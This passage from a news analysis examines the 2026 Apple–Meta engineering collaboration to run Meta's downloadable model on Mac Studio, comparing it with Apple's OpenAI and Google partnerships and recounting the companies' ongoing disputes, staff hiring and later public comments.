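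Fried's other examples of such alliances are much larger. Anthropic leases computing capacity from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year while competing with its AI business, and Microsoft is investing billions in Anthropic despite its long partnership with OpenAI. Such commitments are expensive to abandon, whereas the model would still run on the Macs if Apple and Meta stopped working together.

Rijo is more cautious, and stresses that the companies disclosed no financial terms and announced nothing for Siri or the iPhone. But the article's summary says there is "no money involved", which nobody outside the companies can know. Its main text makes the safer claim that nothing in the reporting suggests a payment.

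CNBC, as 董 relays it, places Meta at the end of a list of Apple's AI partners. The comparison is useful mainly because the Meta project differs so much from the other two:

| Partner | What the partnership provides | Where the model runs | Part of Siri or Apple Intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 2024 | ChatGPT's answers through Siri | In the cloud | Yes |
| Google, from 2026 | Gemini models and Google's cloud infrastructure | In the cloud | Yes |
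| Meta, October 2026 | A model that users download and run themselves | On the user's own Macs | No |

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features built into its devices. Putting a partner's model there makes Apple answerable to an enormous number of customers for what the model does. Helping a few developers run a model they have downloaded carries hardly any of that risk.

The OpenAI partnership also suggests that such arrangements may not last. OpenAI said in court documents that the Siri integration had performed far below expectations, according to 董. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI. *Apple sues former partner OpenAI*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Apple accused OpenAI of systematically stealing trade secrets to develop consumer hardware, in a complaint that focuses on former Apple employees. OpenAI denies the allegations. Meta also makes consumer hardware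 and employs many former Apple employees, so a similar dispute could arise between Apple and Meta.

The most sceptical reading is that the whole collaboration was marketing. The timing and the choice of demonstrations support this. Rijo points out that Apple sells the Mac Studio for both of the jobs shown, editing an iPhone app and cutting video. But Apple did surprisingly little to advertise the result, with one post from Ternus and a technical article that few customers will read. The software also works, at least in Apple's tests. The companies' motive can fairly be called marketing, but the collaboration also involved real engineering.

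### Where they are still fighting

The companies' last public partnership ended in 2017, when Apple removed the Facebook features built into the iPhone's software. Two years later, Apple briefly disabled Facebook's internal test apps after Facebook misused a developer certificate to distribute an app that collected people's data. Several months of shared engineering is a real change from that history.

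The cooperation didn't stop the disputes between the two companies. App Tracking Transparency is still in force, and Apple softened its prompt in parts of Europe because of pressure from competition authorities, not to help Meta. The row over the Muse agent and private messages came on 2 October, when the joint work must have been nearly finished.

The project probably also overlapped with a dispute in Brussels. Some Meta employees were trying to get regulators to loosen Apple's control of the iPhone while their colleagues were probably helping Apple sell Macs. European Union law requires Apple to let other companies' devices pair with iPhones more easily. This matters a great deal to Meta because its smart glasses depend on a phone and compete with Apple's own wearables. *Meta challenges Apple’s plan for EU-mandated third-party device interoperability* (Mendes, 2026) describes a months-long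 argument over how Apple should comply, which was still going on in July.

Meta has also kept hiring Apple's people. Laporte (2026) recalls in *Apple et Meta* that it hired many of Apple's AI staff in 2025 and then Alan Dye, who had led Apple's software design. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Former Software Design Chief Alan Dye on Why He Joined Meta* (2026), Dye said that Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, recruited him over dinner. Laporte adds that some people inside Apple were quietly pleased to see Dye go, so losing him may not have hurt Apple much.

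Gross's role makes the hiring harder to judge. Technology firms have long resented losing staff to one another, but in this case the hiring also seems to have given the two companies someone who could start a conversation.

### What has happened since

The next public comment on the relationship came on 3 December, when Bosworth and Dye gave a joint interview to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. Bosworth said relations were easing day by day, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面. He attributed this to Apple's weakness. EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* (2026) reports his argument that Apple once led the industry and had little reason to seek partners, but now trails in data, computing resources, talent and models. He said the companies could cooperate in several areas but would remain rivals.

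Bosworth has an obvious interest in this version. In the same interview he mentioned that some Apple employees were considering new jobs, which sounds like recruitment. Laporte thinks some people might call Bosworth's account an alternative reality, and describes the thaw as very self-interested. Apple's deal with Google suggests that Apple needed outside models, which gives Bosworth's account some support. But that need doesn't explain the Mac Studio project well, because Muse Spark Open fills no gap in Apple's own products.

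界面 lists other signs of improvement: Meta's apps for the iPad, Apple TV and CarPlay (Apple's system for car displays), and the Muse assistant on the Apple Watch. These are weaker evidence than they look, because developers often release apps for Apple's devices without being on good terms with the company, and Meta kept Facebook and Instagram on the iPhone through the worst of the tracking dispute. The apps do show that Meta considers Apple's smaller platforms worth its effort.

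By early December, neither company appeared to have announced the use of Meta's models in Apple Intelligence, which Fried said would be more significant. According to GeekPark, The Wall Street Journal reported talks between the companies in 2024 about using Meta's Llama, and Gurman then reported that Apple had already dropped the idea over privacy concerns.

Those concerns may have had more to do with Meta's reputation than with where the data would go. Apple could in principle have downloaded Llama's weights and run the model on its own servers without sending Meta any data. If reputation was the obstacle, running models locally doesn't fully remove it. But a Mac Studio owner chooses to download Meta's model, whereas an iPhone owner would find it built in.

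The licence would also be an obstacle. It requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, which Apple is unlikely to want in Siri, so Apple would probably have to negotiate different terms. Like any other company, Apple could already build the smaller Muse Glimmer into its software without asking Meta.
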